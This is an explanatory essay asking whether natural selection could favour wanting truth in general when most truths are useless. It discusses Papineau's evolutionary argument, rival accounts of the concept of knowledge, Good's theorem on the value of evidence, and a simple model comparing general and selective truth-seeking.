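# Could natural selection favour valuing truth in general when most truths are useless?

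## The question and the distinctions it needs

In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, David Papineau illustrates how we use the word "knowledge" with the example of a man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in a garden. People would call the counting a complete waste of time, but they would not deny that the man knows how many blades there are. Countless truths are like this one, and almost nobody wants them. Yet people go to great trouble over some questions whose answers have no obvious practical use, such as how the universe began or questions in metaphysics.

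Whether natural selection could have given humans a desire for truth in general, including useless truths, is a question for both evolutionary biology and epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief. The argument that it could have is that most truths never benefit those who believe them, but a few bring great benefits, and nobody can tell beforehand which. A creature that wants truth in general may therefore do better than one that wants only the truths that look useful. The main rival view is that selection favours useful beliefs rather than true ones as such, so it would have produced at most an interest in matters that bear on some need.

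The argument compares two dispositions. A general truth-seeking disposition is a standing tendency to seek true beliefs on any subject, whether or not they look useful. A selective disposition is a tendency to seek only those truths that some sign, or usefulness cue, marks as likely to be useful. The cue could be surprise, or relevance to a present need such as thirst.

The idea behind the argument is older than its evolutionary form. In the 1907 lecture *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, William James imagined being lost and starving in the woods and finding what looks like a cow-path. If he believes truly that there is a house at the end of it, he follows the path and lives. On most other days the belief is useless to him. But almost any object may matter some day, so James saw an advantage in keeping a "general stock of extra truths" in memory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of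 Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, Richard Foley argued much later that a broad range of true beliefs is useful because everyone will meet new situations, and such beliefs improve the chance of coping with them. James and Foley offer a person a reason to collect truths, whereas the evolutionary argument is about creatures that collect truths without having any such reason in mind.

The argument depends on the difference between a truth that is pointless and one that only looks pointless in advance. Chase Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, takes the term "pointless truth" from Jonathan Kvanvig and uses it for a truth that brings its believer no benefit apart from whatever value lies in believing truly. Whether a truth is pointless in this sense depends on the person and perhaps on the time. The number of blades in a lawn, for example, might be useful to someone who sells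 grass seed. If every truth that looked useless really were useless, a creature with the selective disposition would lose nothing by ignoring such truths, and it would save the month it takes to count the blades.

### Four questions

It is easy to run together four questions about the desire for truth:

- The selection question: would natural selection favour a disposition to seek truth?
- The scope question: how general is the disposition that evolved? Does it reach every subject, or only some?
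- The motive question: does its owner want truth for its own sake, or as a means to something else?
- The value question: is truth worth wanting for its own sake, whatever anyone in fact wants?

Suppose that selection did favour wanting to know things. This leaves the scope open. Take a forager who wants to know whether the tiger is in the tree. Papineau spells out what such a person wants: either to believe that the tiger is in the tree when it is, or to believe that it is not in the tree when it is not. If $p$ stands for "the tiger is in the tree" and $Bp$ for "I believe that $p$", the forager wants this to hold:

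$$(Bp \wedge p) \vee (B\neg p \wedge \neg p)$$

A creature could have hundreds of wants of this form, about predators, water and rivals, and not one about grass. A general desire for truth has the same form but puts no restriction on $p$. Selection might have strongly favoured the narrow wants and never produced the general one. (The fact that people leave their lawns uncounted does not show that their desire is narrow, though. A weak desire for truth on every subject would lose to nearly anything else a person could do with a month.)

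The scope of a person's desire for truth does not settle the motive behind it. Someone can want truth on all subjects and want it only for what it may bring. James recommended a stock of truths about more or less everything, but in the same lecture he denied that possessing truth is "an end in itself", since he took it to be a means to other satisfactions. Someone can also want one particular truth for its own sake and have little curiosity about anything else. For example, a woman who grew up with adoptive parents may want to know who her birth parents were, with no further purpose.

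Wanting something for its own sake does not make it worth wanting. Wrenn cites John Stuart Mill, who held that only happiness is good in itself but recognised that people also value wealth and power for their own sakes. A miser, for example, loves money itself, though money is good only for what it buys. Wrenn thinks truth may be similar. In his view, people would probably care about truth for its own sake even if it had no value in itself, so their caring is weak evidence that it does. Kvanvig disagrees with him about whether pointless truths have value, but both accept that people sometimes pursue them.

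Answering the value question does not settle the selection question either. Even if every true belief is good in itself, including the grass count, that goodness does not by itself help anyone leave more descendants, and selection spreads a heritable tendency only if those who have it do. Some philosophers have tried to reason in the opposite direction, from selection to value. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, hearts have the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. If selection likewise shaped human cognitive systems to produce true beliefs, then producing them is the function of those systems, and this might seem to give true beliefs at least some value. Ruth Millikan, who developed this account of functions, thought that functions carry standards of right and wrong performance, but Peter Godfrey-Smith and others have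 denied it. The step from "selection produced this" to "this is good" is therefore a disputed philosophical claim that biology alone cannot establish.

### Selection for a trait and by-products

A trait was selected *for* an effect if it spread because that effect helped individuals with the trait leave more descendants. Other traits spread only because they accompany traits that were selected. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, and the sound they make played no part. Biologists call these accompanying traits by-products, or "spandrels", a term Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed in 1979 from architecture, where it means the roughly triangular space left over when a builder sets a dome on arches.

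A by-product of evolution can be useful. Papineau's examples are arithmetic and music. People who were good at them may well have had more children on average, but other abilities, with their own evolutionary explanations, are enough to account for how arithmetic and music arose and lasted. There has also probably been too little time since they entered human culture for genes that favour them to spread. So showing that a trait is widespread and helps people who have it is not enough to show that natural selection favoured it.

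A desire for truth could have arisen with or without selection for it. Suppose that human ancestors evolved the ability to think about what others believe, along with means-end reasoning, which is choosing an action by working out from one's beliefs what each available action would bring about. They could then notice that people with false beliefs tend to fail, and deliberately look for ways to avoid error, even if no gene had ever spread because it made people want truth. Papineau first explains the human talent for careful inquiry along these lines, then argues that selection may also have favoured a desire for truth. He also allows that the taste for research without practical use might come from culture rather than genes. Anyone who claims that selection favoured the desire itself therefore has to claim that ancestors who had more of it left more descendants because of the true beliefs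 it led them to.

### Evolutionary explanations and a creature's own motives

Even if that claim is right, it explains why the desire exists without describing what the person wants. Sex is the standard illustration. The psychologist Diana Fleischman treats sexual pleasure as a primary reinforcer, meaning a reward that strengthens behaviour without prior learning, and argues that evolution shaped it to reinforce behaviour that leads to conception. Yet many people who want sex take care to prevent conception. This doesn't make their desire any less a desire for sex, or the evolutionary explanation any less correct.

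Biologists and philosophers distinguish a creature's proximate goals, the things it pursues, such as food, warmth or sex, from the reproductive success that explains why it evolved to pursue them. If truth is a proximate goal, people may want it with no thought of its usefulness, just as a hungry person may want a meal with no thought of survival. This could be so even if the desire for truth evolved because true beliefs were useful. But an evolutionary origin doesn't show that people want truth for its own sake either, since an evolved interest in truth might work entirely through people's awareness that true beliefs help them get other things.

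These two possibilities differ in whether the desire is final or instrumental. A final desire is for something for its own sake (writers on artificial intelligence usually say "terminal"), while an instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else that its owner wants. One test is whether a person would still want the thing after becoming certain that it would lead to nothing further. A traveller who wants to know a train's departure time loses interest when the trip is cancelled. Someone who still wants to know how the universe began, after conceding that the answer will never make any difference to anything, appears to have a final desire to know. The test is rough because people enjoy finding things out, so what looks like a desire for truth may be a desire for the pleasure of having a question answered.

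A person can have both kinds of desire for the same thing. Most people want to be healthy because illness stops them from doing what they like, but they also want health for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives health as an example of something with final value, or worth for its own sake, and contrasts it with a pile of cash in a mattress, which is good only for what it can buy. But these are claims about what is valuable, and "final" and "instrumental" mean something different when they describe a desire. The miser's desire for the cash is final even though the cash has only instrumental value.

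"Desire" may also suggest more feeling than the argument requires. Papineau means only a preference that shows itself in means-end reasoning. If selection gave people a desire for truth in this sense, it made them more likely to choose actions that they expected to yield true beliefs. A person could have such a desire without any passion for knowledge.

### Accurate beliefs and an appetite for more of them

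A creature may be good at getting things right without wanting to find out more. Its accuracy is the proportion of its beliefs that are true, while its appetite for truth is how much food, time or safety it will give up to gain more true beliefs. If one animal has ten beliefs, all true, and another has a thousand, of which nine hundred are true, the second is less accurate but has ninety times as many truths to draw on, along with a hundred errors. Which animal is better off depends on what the truths are about and how much harm the errors do.

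Selection could favour accurate senses without favouring a desire to learn. Where food drifts past and exploring risks predation, an animal could do well by perceiving its immediate surroundings reliably and never seeking to learn anything else. Selection could also favour a stronger desire to learn without improving accuracy, if a species' senses were already good enough and the individuals that explored more left more young. The reliability of human perception and memory is therefore not evidence that people evolved to want truth. The ability to think about truth is not evidence of this either. As Papineau points out, understanding that other people can be mistaken might supply the concept of truth, but someone can have the concept without wanting their own beliefs to be true.

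Humans clearly have appetites of roughly the right kind. *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2020) describes the curiosity that leads children to ask for explanations as an "affective drive state", a felt push towards finding an explanation. But a child can have a strong drive of this kind and still end up with false beliefs. A child who asks why it thunders and is told that giants are moving their furniture may go away content. If a false explanation relieves the curiosity as well as a true one would, it is not obvious that the child wanted the truth. In a family that mostly gives honest answers, though, the same curiosity would still lead the child to many true beliefs.

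## The case that natural selection made people want truth as such

Papineau comes to the desire for truth through a puzzle about human intelligence. People do badly on simple problems in probability and logic, yet humans have sent people to the moon. Suppose, for example, that 1% of people like you have a certain cancer, and that a test for it detects every case but also gives a positive result in 10% of people who don't have it. If you test positive, how likely is it that you have the cancer? Most people get problems like this wrong. Out of 1,000 people like you, 10 have the cancer and all test positive, but so do 99 of the other 990, so the chance is 10 in 109, or about 9%.

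Papineau's explanation is that people can notice that their quick judgements are unreliable and deliberately use better methods, such as doing a sum on paper instead of guessing. Ancient astronomers kept written records because they saw that this would save them from false beliefs about the past, and courts follow elaborate procedures to reduce the risk of a false verdict. To do these things, people have to aim at true beliefs and work out how to get them, but they don't need an evolved talent for probability or law. He argues that they need only understanding of other minds and means-end reasoning, the two abilities that he takes to have produced careful inquiry as a by-product.

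### Why a creature that reasons needs truths

To test whether children understand other minds, psychologists tell them a story about a girl called Sally, who puts her sweets in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, her mother moves the sweets to a drawer. The psychologists then ask where Sally will look for them. Children begin to answer "in the basket" between the ages of three and four. Anyone who gives this answer understands that a belief can be wrong, and can start to think about how to avoid having false beliefs.

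Under Papineau's strict definition, a creature has means-end reasoning only if it can combine separate pieces of general information to choose an action, even when neither it nor its ancestors have ever experienced that action bringing the result it wants. He imagines an animal that shakes trees for fruit when it is hungry and throws things at bears when they come near. If the animal meets a bear and has nothing to throw, it will think of shaking a tree for ammunition if it can combine what it knows about trees and bears, but not if the two behaviours are separate habits.

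The ability to combine facts can make a true belief useful in more situations. For the animal with separate habits, knowing that shaking the tree brings down fruit is useful only when it is hungry. The animal that can combine facts can also use this knowledge against bears, and perhaps for purposes that have not yet come up. Ten facts can be paired in 45 ways, and twenty in 190. Most of the pairs will never be useful, but it becomes hard to predict which facts will matter. Errors spread in the same way, since one false belief among twenty appears in 19 of the pairs.

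According to the University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, the philosopher Robert Nozick also thought that even one false belief spreads error to others, so a strict rule of believing only what is true might serve a person's goals best. He suggested that evolution selected for the ability to form true beliefs, or perhaps for valuing truth. This is close to Papineau's conclusion, but Nozick added that many truths are not worth knowing and that approximate truth was enough for survival. A hunter who believes that the herd is half a day's walk away does well enough if it is really a little further.

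Papineau once hoped that means-end reasoning would separate human minds from those of other animals, but in *Human Minds* tries a series of definitions of it and finds that, on each one, some other animal can do it too. For example, a dog that goes to its food when it sees it will also go there when a bell rings, once it has learned that the bell comes before food. It can do this even if neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by responding to a bell in this way. If other animals can combine information to this extent, the advantage of having more information is probably much older than the human species. A dog that cannot think about true and false beliefs might still have evolved an urge to explore. Perhaps only humans can think of such an urge as a desire to get things right.

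### From the concept of truth to the desire

Understanding that Sally is wrong about the sweets does not make anyone want truth, and Papineau points out that people will look for reliable methods only if they do want it. They might come to want it by reflecting on why plans succeed or fail. They may see that acting on true beliefs usually gets people what they want and acting on false ones usually doesn't, and so want truth as a means to everything else. Papineau thinks this is a lot to ask of early humans. They would have had to think about their own aims in general, and about a general connection between true belief and success, and they could have been good at planning a hunt without ever doing so.

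Here, he argues, natural selection could have made the difference. In steps, the argument is as follows:

1. Creatures that choose their actions by reasoning do better, on the whole, when they have more true beliefs to reason from.
2. Getting true beliefs often takes deliberate effort, such as checking or going to look, and a creature makes this effort only if it wants what the effort will bring.
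3. Early humans could reason about means and ends but did not see that true beliefs in general lead to success, so they did not want truth as a means.
4. Those who nevertheless wanted truth for its own sake made more of the effort, had more true beliefs, and left more descendants.
5. Any gene that made people want truth in itself would therefore have spread.

Papineau regards this as one case of how natural selection sets proximate goals. People want food, warmth and sex instead of simply wanting as many descendants as possible. A person with only that last aim would have to work out that eating berries and staying near the fire contribute to it, and the connections are often obscure. People who wanted food and warmth without seeing these connections would have had an advantage. These goals had gone together with reproductive success well enough in the past, and they were immediate enough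 for people to find ways of achieving them. The connection between truth and reproduction is even less direct. True beliefs help people reproduce by helping them get other things they want, such as food. Someone who wants truth for its own sake gets these benefits without having to notice the connection.

The comparison with food is imperfect, because people can usually tell when they have eaten but cannot tell in the same way when they have reached the truth. Papineau (1993), following the philosopher Bernard Williams, points out in *Philosophical Naturalism* that to have a belief is to take it to be true, so nobody can get rid of false beliefs by looking through their beliefs and picking out the false ones. They have to prevent errors in advance, by using methods that generally give true results. A desire for truth therefore helps people only if it makes them careful about how they form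 beliefs. A desire merely to have an answer would be easier to satisfy but much less useful.

The third step of the argument has a more serious gap. People who have never noticed that truth in general leads to success may still see that many particular truths would help them. A forager who wants fruit can see that it would help to know which tree has some, and will go and look. She doesn't need a theory of truth to do this, or a desire for truth in itself. Papineau accepts that people could improve their methods of inquiry simply by wanting answers to particular questions. If so, the only truths that early humans would have neglected are those whose uses they could not foresee. The argument works only if these truths, taken together, were valuable enough to justify the effort of seeking them.

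In discussing scientific research, Papineau suggests that people may seek truth regardless of its use because their ancestors could not tell when it would help them reproduce. This is the strongest form of his argument, because it explains why a desire for truth in general could do better than a desire for answers to obviously practical questions. The argument depends on how often truths that looked useless later proved useful, how much they helped, and how great a disadvantage it was to seek them along with all the rest. Papineau does not estimate any of these, though he answers the objection that the disadvantage would have been too great, mainly by saying that evolution often produces designs that are less than optimal.

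### How little a "desire" for truth involves

A desire in Papineau's sense is only a preference that shows up in means-end reasoning. A hunter who comes across tracks he doesn't recognise can walk on or spend ten minutes following them to find out what made them. A desire for truth in this sense would make him somewhat more likely to follow them, though hunger or tiredness may outweigh it.

To desire truth even in this thin sense, the hunter must expect to learn something by following the tracks, and this must be part of why he follows them. An animal that turns its head towards a noise by reflex does not have this desire, because it has not chosen the movement by considering its effects. Nor does a man who follows the tracks because he likes walking. The definition does not specify where the desire comes from, so people who learned to care about truth entirely from their parents and teachers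 would have it too.

Under this definition, even a very weak preference counts as a desire for truth, which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. Papineau could be right even if people would give up little for a truth that looks useless. A preference that led the hunter to follow the tracks one extra time in a hundred would count, though it might make hardly any difference to his life.

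### Genes that make a custom easier to learn

Papineau has a version of the argument that avoids the doubt that a gene could, by itself, make someone want anything as abstract as truth. Suppose one of our ancestors realised that finding out the truth was useful. The practice spread to their family or band, and those who picked it up quickly did much better than those who didn't. Natural selection would then have favoured any gene that made the practice easier to pick up. Such a gene might only make a child slightly more likely to acquire a preference for truth when the adults nearby set an example. In a band without the custom, it might do nothing useful.

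Papineau counts this as selection of a desire for truth, because the genes spread by making people more likely to choose actions that promised true beliefs. He also points out that the process could repeat. Once everyone in the band learned the custom easily, they could develop it further, and the more elaborate custom would give a new advantage to people who were good at learning it.

Biologists call this sort of process the Baldwin effect, and Papineau has used it to explain other human abilities. *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (Papineau 2004) discusses the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who holds that, apart from language, most distinctively human mental powers come from the rich culture in which children grow up, without special genes for each. Papineau replies that if it mattered for children to learn their elders' knowledge of animals and plants, selection should have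 strongly favoured genes that helped them learn it quickly. Sterelny doubts that the Baldwin effect was important here, because people go on developing such abilities into adolescence. But genes might help a child with the basic categories while culture supplies the details. Papineau thinks the useful question about any human ability is whether it depends significantly on genes that spread because they fostered it, even if it also depends heavily on upbringing.

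The version with culture needs only a small genetic change, and there has probably been enough time for it. Papineau thinks people have had the intellectual resources to pursue truth for at least 100,000 years.

In the original argument, people needed a desire for truth in itself because they could not see that truth was useful. But in this version, somebody did see it and taught others. Learners who understood the lesson could want truth as a means, and it is less clear what they would gain by wanting it for its own sake. Papineau could answer that children copy what adults care about long before they understand why, so a child might come to value truth in itself from adults who valued it for its results. Also, teaching children to read tracks carefully and to question travellers about water would have favoured genes for learning those habits. It would have favoured a desire for truth on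 every subject only if the custom was that general, or if children tended to generalise from the cases they saw.

### Pure research as evidence

Papineau's first piece of evidence is pure research, such as the study of how the universe began. Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, quotes similar observations by two other philosophers. Alvin Goldman remarked that the extinction of the dinosaurs fascinates people although knowing its cause "would have no material impact on our lives". William Alston thought that humans seem to have a "built-in drive" to get to the truth about things that interest them.

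These examples are good evidence that people want some truths without having a practical use in mind, since it would be far-fetched to say that everyone who reads about dinosaurs hopes to profit from it. But the examples don't show that natural selection produced this interest, which, as Papineau allows, may come from culture. Children in a society that admires and pays scholars may grow up wanting to be like them. Nearly everyone who does pure research was raised in such a society, so the existence of pure research does little to show how much of the interest is due to genes. Papineau says only that the evolutionary explanation should not be ruled out.

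Nozick's work suggests another explanation. According to the University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, he held that evolution gave people the capacity to reason but that they can use it for purposes other than those for which it evolved. Perhaps a mind that evolved to deal with predators and rivals can study the stars once its owner is safe and fed. This explains why people can do cosmology but not why they want to. Nozick also suggests a motive. According to the university's summary of his previous chapter, a person who adopts a strict rule of believing only truths may come to give each truth a "symbolic utility", a value that does not depend on its consequences. Such a person could care about useless truths because of a rule they adopted for practical reasons, without any gene for wanting truth.

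Pure research also covers a rather special set of subjects. The origin of the universe and the death of the dinosaurs are large and dramatic, and Alston's drive extends only to things that pique people's curiosity. Nobody does pure research on the number of blades of grass in private gardens. A weak desire for all truths combined with a strong interest in a few subjects would produce this pattern, but so would an interest in those few subjects alone. Pure research is therefore evidence that human curiosity goes beyond practical needs, but poor evidence that it extends to truth as such.

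### The concept of knowledge as evidence

Papineau's second piece of evidence is how people use the word "knowledge", as in the case of the grass counter. When they judge whether someone knows something, they consider whether the person's way of forming the belief is reliable, and ignore how much time and effort it took and whether the belief matters. They make these judgements easily and agree about them even in surprisingly intricate cases, although philosophers have struggled to state the rules. Papineau infers that the concept probably has some genetic basis. He proposes that people have an evolved mental module, a fast and automatic system, for identifying reliable ways of forming true beliefs. Since the module ignores effort and importance, he sees it as one case in which selection favoured finding the truth regardless of the time and effort required.

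This inference goes from a standard people use to something they want, but people often use standards without wanting everything that meets them. For example, people call a knife "sharp" regardless of its price or whether anyone needs it, and this doesn't show that they want every knife to be sharp. Earlier in the same essay, Papineau says that the way we use "knowledge" does nothing to show that reliability is more basic or more important than cost and significance. He also introduces the module as something that may have evolved in addition to a desire for truth. So even if humans have the module, it remains to be shown that they have the desire.

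The philosopher Edward Craig offered a different account, in which people need the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. If a stranger has come over the hills and you want to know whether there is water on the other side, you need to know whether he is likely to be right. It doesn't matter to you whether he spent an hour or a month finding out, or whether he cares about the answer himself. Similarly, a merchant who wants to sell the right amount of grass seed can use the grass counter's result, however foolish the counter was to spend a month getting it. The informant makes the effort, and the importance of a fact varies with who is asking. A concept for picking informants would therefore ignore both the effort and the importance, even among people who wanted only truths they could put to practical use.

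Papineau responds to Craig's account in *Philosophical Naturalism*. He starts from people's own wish to avoid error and argues that "knowledge" is the name for the state they must reach to do so, namely having true beliefs from a reliable source. He objects that judging informants is only a special case of this, but grants that it may have come first in history, because worrying about other people's reliability takes less sophistication than worrying about your own. In the book he assumes that humans want true beliefs and uses this to explain the concept of knowledge, while in the later essay he uses the concept as evidence for the desire. This is legitimate if the desire explains the concept better than anything else does, but Craig's account explains the same feature at least as well.

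Queloz (2019), in *Genealogy and Knowledge-First Epistemology*, argues that Craig's account models the needs that the concept of knowledge serves, and that Craig did not intend it as a record of how the concept arose. The account shows that the need for informants would be enough to produce a concept that ignores how much effort a truth takes to learn and how important it is, but it is unknown whether the concept arose that way.

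Goldman reasoned in the opposite direction from Papineau. In a 1986 passage quoted in Bondy's doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Goldman says that people often desire truth for its own sake, and that it would "hardly be surprising" if intellectual norms therefore treated true belief as a value in its own right. This is plausible, but the norms are not good evidence of the desire, because the need for trustworthy informants would make them unsurprising even if people had no such desire.

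Papineau also predicts that his proposed module will sometimes give a verdict that careful thought rejects, because quick mental systems take shortcuts. Similarly, two lines of equal length can still look unequal after you have measured them. He thinks philosophers have already found such verdicts, in cases where someone reaches a true belief by a reliable method and most people still deny that it is knowledge. But these verdicts are mistakes only if the concept of knowledge is supposed to track reliability and nothing else. Philosophers who reject that theory take the same cases as evidence that knowledge requires something more. Even if Papineau is right about the cases, they support the existence of the module but add no support for a desire for truth.

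His later work separates the concept of knowledge even further from the pursuit of truth. Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, calls the concept "a relic of a bygone age" and argues that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence and hampers people in other activities. Papineau (2019), in *Knowledge Is Crude*, describes it as a Stone Age concept that gets in the way of finding the truth, though he still holds that truth is important. This is consistent with the evolutionary story, since a rough test of whom to believe could have served people well in the Stone Age and still mislead a modern jury. But if people who care about truth would now do better without the concept, then its universal use is weak evidence of how much people care about truth.

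## When a general preference for truth pays better than a selective one

Papineau does not estimate the benefits and drawbacks of seeking truths that look useless. These would be very hard to measure for early humans, but we can work out which values would favour a general disposition to seek truth and which a selective one. The basic tool is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing.

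### What one fact is worth

Suppose that a forager can dig for roots near the camp, which will certainly bring her 4 units of food, or walk to a distant fig tree. There is a 30% chance that the tree is in fruit. If it is, she will come back with 10 units, and if it isn't, with nothing. The walk brings 3 units on average, so if she knows nothing more she should dig. Now suppose that somebody who has just passed the tree can tell her whether it has fruit. If it does, she will walk there and get 10 units, and if it doesn't, she will dig and get 4. Her average is now

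$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8$$

so the information is worth 1.8 units. This is also the most she should pay for it. If she had to spend 2 units of effort to find out about the tree, she would do better to start digging.

All of this value comes from the cases in which she changes her plan. Knowing the number of leaves on the tree is worth nothing to her, because she would do the same thing whatever the number was. Even a relevant fact can be worth nothing. If she sees birds flying towards the tree, she may raise her estimate of the chance of fruit from 30% to 35%, but the walk is then worth only 3.5 units and she should still dig. She should walk only if the chance is above 40%. The birds might still matter if, combined with another sign, they raise her estimate above 40%.

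### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers a person's expected utility, and raises it only if the evidence could change what the person chooses. Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). A horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given this and many other facts. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the probability based on more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

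For the proof, let $A_j$ be the available acts, $H_i$ the hypotheses about how the world is, $u_{ij}$ the utility of act $A_j$ if $H_i$ is true, and $E_k$ the possible results of an observation. For each act and each result, define

$$g(k,j) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is $E_k$. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the results together, and so gets the right-hand side below. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and gets the left-hand side:

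$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The left-hand side can't be smaller, because a person who has seen the result can still do what she would have done without it. The two sides are equal when a single act is best whatever the result. In the forager's case, walking contributes 3 units from the cases with fruit and 0 from the cases without, while digging contributes 1.2 and 2.8. Choosing the best act for each result gives 3 + 2.8 = 5.8 units, while the best single act, digging, gives 1.2 + 2.8 = 4.

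Others had reached similar results before Good. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript from the 1920s, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Knowing the number of blades of grass in a garden would do people no harm if they learned it without effort. A pointless truth makes its believer worse off only through the resources needed to get, keep and use it. Good applied the same condition to evidence that a person already has. He treated consulting one's own records as a further observation, which is justified as long as it uses negligible resources. So even the stock of extra truths that James recommended is harmless only if storing and searching it takes very few resources.

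Skyrms sets out several assumptions behind the proof. One is that the observation doesn't change the thing observed. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. Another assumption is that the person expects to learn correctly from the result and then choose the best act in light of it. This is a lot to assume about an animal or an early human. A creature that responds badly to what it learns may be better off ignorant, even if learning takes no time or energy.

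The theorem also depends on a particular theory of rational choice. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, in which people judge an act partly by what doing it would indicate about the world. Suppose that a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars beside it. If you peek into the box first, you will take the thousand dollars as well, whatever you see. Taking both would be evidence that the box is empty, so an evidential decision theorist would presumably refuse to peek. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not apply to people whose beliefs are too imprecise for exact probabilities, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler describes the traditional reply, that apparent exceptions conceal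 a cost of learning. Whoever is right, foragers do not often face reliable predictors, and the costs of learning are a much more common reason for them to stay ignorant.

Biologists have proved a version of the theorem with expected reproduction in place of utility. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, show that if collecting information lowers expected reproduction by $c$ and the information can't improve what the animal does, its value is exactly $-c$. Information can't help, for example, when only one action gives any chance of survival, or when the animal's surroundings are so constant that it could observe only one thing. They suggest that this result may help to explain sleep. An animal resting in a safe place might as well keep its senses alert unless alertness itself lowers its expected reproduction, and if alertness can do that, a month of counting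 grass certainly can.

### A model of the two dispositions

A simple model shows how the costs and benefits combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a creature keeps meeting facts that it could learn. A share $p$ of them are useful, and each useful fact eventually brings a benefit $V$. The others bring nothing. Learning any fact costs $c$ in time, food or danger. A creature with the general disposition learns every fact it meets, so its average gain per fact met is

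$$pV - c$$

A creature with the selective disposition first checks each fact for a usefulness cue, which costs $k$. The cue marks a share $h$ of the useful facts and a share $f$ of the useless ones, and the creature learns only the facts that it marks. Its average gain per fact met is

$$hp(V - c) - f(1-p)c - k$$

The general disposition does better when

$$(1-h)p(V-c) + k \;>\; (1-p)(1-f)c$$

The left-hand side is what the selective creature loses by missing some useful facts, plus the effort it puts into checking. The right-hand side is what it saves by not pursuing useless facts.

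Let one fact in a hundred be useful ($p = 0.01$), and let a useful fact be worth 500 times what it costs to learn ($V = 500$, $c = 1$). The cue wrongly marks a tenth of the useless facts ($f = 0.1$), and checking for it costs a tenth as much as learning ($k = 0.1$). For every 1,000 facts that the creatures meet, 10 are useful, and the results are:

| Disposition | Facts learned | Useful facts learned | Benefit | Cost of learning | Cost of checking | Net gain |
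|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Selective, $h = 0.5$ | 104 | 5 | 2,500 | 104 | 100 | 2,296 |
| Selective, $h = 0.9$ | 108 | 9 | 4,500 | 108 | 100 | 4,292 |

The general creature gains 4 per fact met. The selective creature gains about 2.3 if the cue finds half of the useful facts and about 4.3 if it finds nine-tenths of them. The two break even when this share, $h$, is about 0.84. A cue that finds half of the useful facts still marks useful facts five times as often as useless ones, but the creature that relies on it saves only 896 units of learning and misses out on 2,500 units of benefit.

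This is consistent with Good's theorem, which implies that a creature can't expect to do worse by attending to a free, informative cue if it uses the cue well. The selective creature does worse because it uses the cue badly. When $h$ is 0.5, there are 896 unmarked facts, of which 5 are useful. Learning them all would use 896 units and bring 2,500, so the creature should learn them too, and then it has no use for the cue. When $h$ is 0.9, there are 892 unmarked facts, of which only one is useful. Learning them all would use 892 units and bring 500, so the creature is right to leave them.

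Leaving aside the effort of checking, general learning is better than selective learning exactly when the truths that look useless would, taken together, be useful enough to justify the effort of learning them. Papineau's argument depends on this having been true of early humans, but it can hold even if most of those truths were individually not worth learning.

The result depends on how common useful facts are. If only one fact in a thousand is useful and the other numbers stay the same, the general creature uses 1,000 units to gain 500, a net loss of 0.5 per fact it encounters. The selective creature still gains about 0.05 per fact when $h$ is 0.5 and about 0.25 when $h$ is 0.9.

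### When nobody can tell which truths will be useful

If nobody can tell in advance which truths will pay, the cue in the model is worthless and marks useful and useless facts equally often ($h = f$). The selective creature's gain is then

$$f(pV - c) - k$$

A selective creature that can't tell in advance which facts will be useful gets only a fraction of the general creature's gain or loss, and it also spends effort on checking. It would do better to learn everything if the average fact is worth the effort of learning, and nothing if it isn't.

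Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't favour truth-seeking. It removes the advantage of being selective, but whether it is better to learn everything or nothing still depends on whether $pV$ is greater than $c$. Large benefits from a few truths aren't enough either. If one fact in a thousand is useful and its benefit is $500c$, a creature that learns all thousand ends up $500c$ worse off than one that learns none.

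General learning can be worthwhile even when very few facts are useful, provided it takes little effort. With $V = 500$ and $c = 1$, more than one fact in 500 must be useful. If $c$ falls to 0.01, the threshold falls to one in 50,000. Glancing at an unfamiliar plant on the way to the river, or listening to a neighbour's story, may take almost no effort, while counting grass for a month takes a great deal. Selection could therefore favour a weak preference for truth on every subject, strong enough to make people look and listen when doing so is easy, but too weak to make them sacrifice much for truths that look useless. Such a preference would meet Papineau's thin definition of a desire.

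Unpredictability can affect which subjects are worth learning about, however. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, consider an agent that gets a reward whenever something comes up and it knows the right response. If the agent has met the thing $n$ times before, the probability that it knows the response is $1 - e^{-n}$, so every further encounter adds less than the one before. When the thing has probability $q$ of coming up, the value of learning a little more about it is

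$$q\,e^{-n}$$

If the agent's past encounters don't predict what will come up, it gains most by learning about whatever it knows least. But if familiar things are more likely to come up again, so that $q$ is proportional to $n$, past experience serves as a usefulness cue. The value is then proportional to $n e^{-n}$, which is zero for something entirely new and greatest at $n = 1$, so the agent should concentrate on things it has met but not yet mastered.

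Dubey and Griffiths give a reason for broad curiosity in an unpredictable world. But their agent gives up nothing by learning and only has to decide what to learn about next. A creature that could eat or rest instead of learning also has to decide whether to learn at all.

### When there is more to learn than anyone can learn

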